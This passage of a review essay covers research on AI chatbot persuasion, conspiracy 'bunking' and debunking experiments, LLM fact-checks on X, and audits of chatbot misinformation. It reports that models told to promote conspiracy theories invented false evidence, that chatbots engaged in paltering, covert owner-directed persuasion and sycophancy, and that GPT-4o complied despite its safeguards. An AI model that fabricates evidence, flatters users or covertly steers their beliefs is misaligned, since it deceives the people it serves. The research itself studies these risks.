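Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the proposal more directly. They ran their experiment with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, days before a European Union rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI took effect. A persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. Rand was right about the AI label, which didn't reduce the effect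 because at least 98 percent of each group already knew they were talking to an AI.

How to read the *Nature* results also depends on whether participants knew the chatbot's motive. Rand told Scaling Laws that participants in the American experiment did not know the chatbot had an agenda, but Nature Asia reported that participants knew it would try to persuade them. If Rand is right, a campaign that openly identified its chatbot should expect a smaller effect than his team found.

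Warnings seem to do much less to protect a conspiracy belief. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. Rand also described an unpublished experiment in which his team told Democrats that the debunking chatbot had been trained on Republican speeches and Fox News, and told Republicans that it had been trained on left-wing equivalents. Participants thought the chatbot was more biased, but their beliefs changed just as much. Rand thinks people consider the source when an argument leaves them unsure, as political arguments often do, and care less about it when the answer makes sense to them. If so, a warning might weaken political persuasion without making DebunkBot less effective, though Orchinik and Rand have yet to test their warning on conspiracy beliefs.

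Rand told Scaling Laws that OpenAI would not reveal how it made its base model, the one underneath every customized version, and suggested disclosing only what someone had added to it. That would expose a campaign that presented a customized GPT as a neutral adviser, but it would not address his greatest worry, that Altman could bias the base model itself.

### Getting people to talk to it

All these effects come from people who talked to a chatbot. On the Cornell University podcast, Rand himself raised the problem that no Harris voter wants to talk to a Trump chatbot. He thought campaigns might have their chatbots text or call people, as human canvassers do. On Scaling Laws, he predicted a bigger effect from fake social media accounts that befriend people and later start to persuade them, which is close to what he had feared in 2024. He now assumes by default that an account he doesn't recognize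 is not a real person.

Two experiments from 2026, neither by Rand, suggest opposite conclusions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems compete with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. It also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, measured by how much of a £1 bonus people donated. Its advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

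These results agree with Rand's view that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. They also show that the effect can fade within months. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the team detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

The second experiment is closer to Rand's worry about owners. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved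 opinion by 21 points.

This is the best available test of what happens when a chatbot's owner tells it to favor one side, and opinions barely moved. Rand could answer that a company with hundreds of millions of users might leave the instruction in place for years, and that one point can decide a close election. His scenario also involves people who ask the chatbot about the issue, and they may hear far more of its argument than people for whom the topic comes up in passing. But the experiment suggests that "trivial" is a better description of giving the instruction than of changing people's minds with it. The 21-point figure supports Rand's finding in his own experiments that the conversation changes minds if people have it.

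Several writers have concluded that reach matters more than persuasiveness. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and about $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab.

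Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working, and that there is no evidence that it is. This is a fair challenge to the more alarming forecasts, though a well-run covert campaign would leave little to see. Political campaigns may also have been slow to try AI persuasion. Rand told the hosts of Scaling Laws that some political consultants had contacted him, but fewer than he might have expected. He thought most of them still lacked the technical skill, and hoped nobody would tell them about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which could do the technical work for them.

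## 2026: misleading chatbots, debunking bots on social media and trust in AI

At Betaworks in May 2024, Hendrix asked Rand whether helpful chatbots would be drowned out by automated nonsense. Rand answered that bad actors would use LLMs whatever he did, so researchers should look for good uses as well. He said he hoped it would be easier to convince people of true things than to mislead them, and called this "an empirical question".

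Chatbots might be more persuasive when they argue for the truth, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and Rand's experiments suggest that evidence is what persuades people. But a chatbot that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and few people can check it during a conversation.

### Can a chatbot mislead as well as it corrects?

Rand helped run the three experiments, with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026). A revised version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, followed in July. It added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 people. The main change in the team's message is the condition in the new title, "unless it is truth constrained".

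The researchers recruited participants who named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75, so that a chatbot could move them in either direction. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued against the theory or one that argued for it, which they call "bunking". In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to make up evidence.

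The second experiment tested the standard version of GPT-4o with 814 people. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects was well within chance. Despite OpenAI's safeguards, GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to, and the results were similar to those of the first experiment, which used a version without safeguards.

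One participant initially rated their belief that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49 out of 100. After GPT-4o supplied false evidence for the theory, the rating rose to 99. A second chatbot then explained that the trails are condensation, and the rating fell to 10. Like Rand's 9/11 believer, this participant changed their rating much more than most.

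Everyone who had talked to a bunking chatbot got such a correction before leaving. In the second experiment, it lowered belief by 15.4 points on average, to about 3 points below where people had started. The false beliefs could therefore be corrected, but the conditions were close to ideal. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a chatbot that had the whole earlier conversation and rebutted it claim by claim. People misled by a chatbot at home get neither the warning nor the rebuttal.

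In the third experiment, the team told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. The bunking effect was smaller partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the bunking conversations. In those conversations, it often started laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

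When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as without the instruction. It picked suggestive facts and left out their context, which psychologists call paltering. Rand had made much the same point about political chatbots, telling Cornell University that "you can be very misleading using only accurate information". A claim-by-claim fact-check, including the one in the 2024 study, therefore can't show whether a chatbot's overall picture is lopsided, although DebunkBot was at least arguing for conclusions that were mostly true.

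The fourth experiment compared four newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the team told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief, in points | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
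| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and it refused in another 16 percent of conversations. OpenAI had evidently changed something since GPT-4o, so a company can build a model that is hard to use for propaganda. Judging by the other three models, companies do not do this by default. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini, though the share of its claims that were false was about half of theirs. This fits Rand's earlier observation that lies are not especially compelling.

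The results for average belief did not support Rand's hope. People did not resist false arguments any better than true ones, and true arguments had an advantage only when the instructions or the model's training gave them one. Rand reposted a fair summary on Bluesky, which said that telling the AI not to lie "might help". He was less careful in May 2026, when he told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are "particularly vulnerable to evidence" because most are implausible and the truth makes more sense once people hear it. His own participants had found invented evidence for such theories about as convincing as the evidence against them. They were undecided rather than committed believers, but his explanation should apply to them too.

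Some other results are more hopeful. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7 percent that far, and the fourth experiment showed the same pattern. Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After bunking by Claude or Grok, it rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. Perhaps people are more careful about what they endorse publicly than about what they privately half believe, although nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

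In the first two experiments, participants said the bunking chatbot gave them more new information, argued better and was more collaborative than the debunking one, and was no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation. In the first experiment, it rose slightly more after bunking (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than after debunking (0.37), and in the second the difference was borderline. Participants gave these answers before the team told them what the chatbot had done. Costello and colleagues suggest that the bunking chatbot seemed friendlier because it agreed with something people already half believed. If so, users' approval is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is informing them. People who trusted AI more at the outset changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users changed theirs less.

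### Fact-checking on platforms

Rand became interested in using AI on social media because platforms were too slow to act on misinformation. He told the Betaworks audience that when Facebook identifies a post as misinformation and acts on it, engagement with the post stops, but by then people have already shared it widely. He concluded that identifying more false posts sooner would be most useful. LLMs are fast, but Rand pointed out that on their own they have no information about a rumour that started that morning.

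To remedy this, he proposed pairing the LLM with an up-to-date database of fact-checks. A master's student he worked with at MIT was trying this. A group at the University of Washington was working on a similar system to write Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to one another's posts and vote on.

AI-written notes have since appeared on X. Among notes that receive a rating, voters judge them helpful about as often as human-written notes, according to Columbia Journalism Review, though their quality varies widely with the bot's developer. A helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is accurate. The magazine also describes a study in which posts with a visible note got fewer retweets and likes. Martin Saveski, who worked on the study, said notes are more likely to reduce engagement the sooner they appear, which supports Rand's emphasis on speed.

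Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading an LLM's fact-check changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

The bots were moderately accurate. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's did so 57.7 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. Rand had said on Scaling Laws that Grok matched the fact-checkers, which is true of the versions that programmers access through an API but not of the bot that people on X were tagging. On 13.6 percent of the posts that both bots checked, one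 rated a claim true and the other rated it false.

### Who decides what is false

Someone has to decide what counts as an error before a bot can correct people. Hendrix asked Rand at Betaworks whether LLMs might become censorious, and Hendrix's transcript includes a story about a student from China who said that conspiracy theories are typically true things that the government wants to hide. Rand called the question fundamental but said it goes far beyond LLMs, because someone always decides what to moderate. He said that having no moderation is also a choice, and that anyone who thinks some content is harmful needs a way to identify it.

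He then described a nationally representative poll of Americans that his team ran the previous summer. Respondents imagined a moderation decision they disagreed with and said how legitimate they would find it, depending on who made it. Across the political spectrum, people ranked experts and fact-checkers highest and AI low. Groups of ordinary users ranked in between if they had some basic reasoning ability and could discuss the case.

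The reply is correct, but it does not fully answer the objection. A human moderator's bad call affects one post, whereas one company's instruction to an LLM can affect millions of answers, and users usually cannot see that instruction. The poll helps explain the appeal of the database idea. If the LLM only passes on what fact-checkers have found, the people the public trusts most still make the decision. However, this does not work for stories that no one has checked yet.

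The question also matters more for some claims than for others. An automated fact-check in the truth-advantage experiments classified 91 percent of the participants' theories as false and 2 percent as true. Few people would object to a bot that says the Moon landings happened. Theories that are neither clearly true nor clearly false are harder cases, such as a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which some participants discussed and on which experts still disagree.

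The popularity of Grok's fact-checks does not necessarily contradict the poll, because a person who asks a chatbot for its opinion can ignore the answer, unlike a platform's decision to remove a post. Attitudes may also have shifted since 2023. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) argued for using AI with Republicans, who tend to distrust fact-checkers. It appeared after Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's collaboration with fact-checkers in January 2025.

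Rand's data suggest that AI will soon be drawn into partisan disputes. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In the survey experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they were told it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity. Rand's summary on Bluesky was "different political tribes, different AI referees". The chatbots were less partisan than their users, since even Grok rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often.

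### DebunkBot on Bluesky

Rand has also put his own chatbot on social media. He told Cornell University that his team was connecting DebunkBot to bots that would search for conspiratorial posts and reply to them automatically. The version he described to The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 runs on Bluesky and evaluates posts that someone has tagged. He said bots for X and Facebook were coming soon.

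Tagging partly answers the objection about who decides, since a person chooses the post. But the post's author still has not asked for a correction. This differs greatly from the experiments, in which people agreed to a conversation and explained their evidence first. *Just the Facts* showed that a single message can have most of the effect of a dialogue, but that message addressed the participant's own reasons. A bot replying on Bluesky may have only a sentence or two to respond to.

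Rand answers that other people read the replies. Persuading these onlookers seems more promising than persuading the person who wrote the post, because they have less pride at stake. Rand gave the newspaper no figures for either group, and *Journal Articles*, the publication list on his website, had no paper on the bots in September 2026.

A more modest use of LLMs is to help people who already argue with conspiracy theorists online. Hendrix mentioned Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project, who studies these "counter-speakers". She doubts that LLMs should do this work themselves but is interested in how they could help the people who do it. Rand agreed that an LLM could suggest things to say. This would keep a person responsible for each reply but give up some of the speed that made AI attractive.

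### Talking to a believer

Rand had already recommended debunkbot.com as practice for a family argument. He told The Wall Street Journal that it was "even better" to take out a phone and let the believer talk to the chatbot on the spot.

The newspaper also asked whether it matters that AI tends to be affirming. Rand described new experiments, not yet written up, in which the debunking chatbot was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. Condescension made the chatbot somewhat less effective, but only when people knew they were talking to an AI. It made no difference when the team told people they were talking to an expert, perhaps because people expect experts to talk down to them.

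Rand gave no sample sizes or effect sizes, so these results are provisional. If they hold, they count against an idea he had considered at Betaworks, that rapport might help GPT-4 persuade people, since it built so much before disagreeing with anyone. A debunking chatbot would need to avoid rudeness but would gain nothing from flattery. People also have reason to avoid rudeness. Rand said condescension made participants less interested in talking to the supposed expert, who could then lose the chance to make an argument that would have worked.

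### Asking an ordinary chatbot

DebunkBot is instructed to correct people, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini have to serve all their users. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that the information from commercial chatbots is "pretty good" in most evaluations he has seen, but he had two reservations. The first was sycophancy. Because companies also want users to like the answers, it is unclear how much a chatbot will correct them and how much it will tell them they are great. The second was that the owner may have told the chatbot not to be neutral, the danger he had stressed when talking about elections.

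NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) broadly supported his overall judgement. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, and chose 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They asked six popular chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results.

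The leading questions were a mild test of sycophancy. When the researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all of them rejected the premise. NPR did not test what happens when a user keeps insisting over a long conversation, which puts more pressure on a chatbot than one loaded question does.

A failure rate of one in four is still high for anyone who relies on the answer. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, and Google objected that many of these contained useful context and that such questions are rare. But some muddled answers had serious flaws. Meta AI repeated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and only mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than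 half the time.

Earlier audits were less favourable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled in a year. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* puts the rate in that NewsGuard audit at 18 percent in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over that year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. They had gained access to the web and could repeat whatever they found there. The 2026 test used different questions and scoring, so it does not show that the trend has reversed.

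A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. In NPR's English test, ChatGPT warned that the numbers for a supposed petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the petition in Mandarin, it cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

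### Breaking news and checking the sources

In 2024, Rand had identified LLMs' limited information about current events as an obstacle, and it caused trouble in the 2026 midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people saw it in its first day and that researchers traced it to a Russia-linked group. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation in answers to users.

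Web access did not solve the problem because there was no authoritative rebuttal online. In the Trump experiment, the chatbot had handled a similar gap partly by admitting how little was known. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, also wants chatbots to warn users when information is limited. The Texas case suggests that ordinary products do not yet give such warnings consistently, even close to an election.

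When Masters of Scale asked Rand in 2025 what it means to be human in the age of AI, he gave what he called a snarky answer, "check the sources". He meant that people should judge for themselves whether the source an AI cites is credible. Checking the sources would have worked in the Texas case, because the pages that AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation. NPR cites a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, also suggests the easier step of asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, since the second answer is usually better.

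*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. People in the study trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A tool for verifying the answers helped make them more sceptical.
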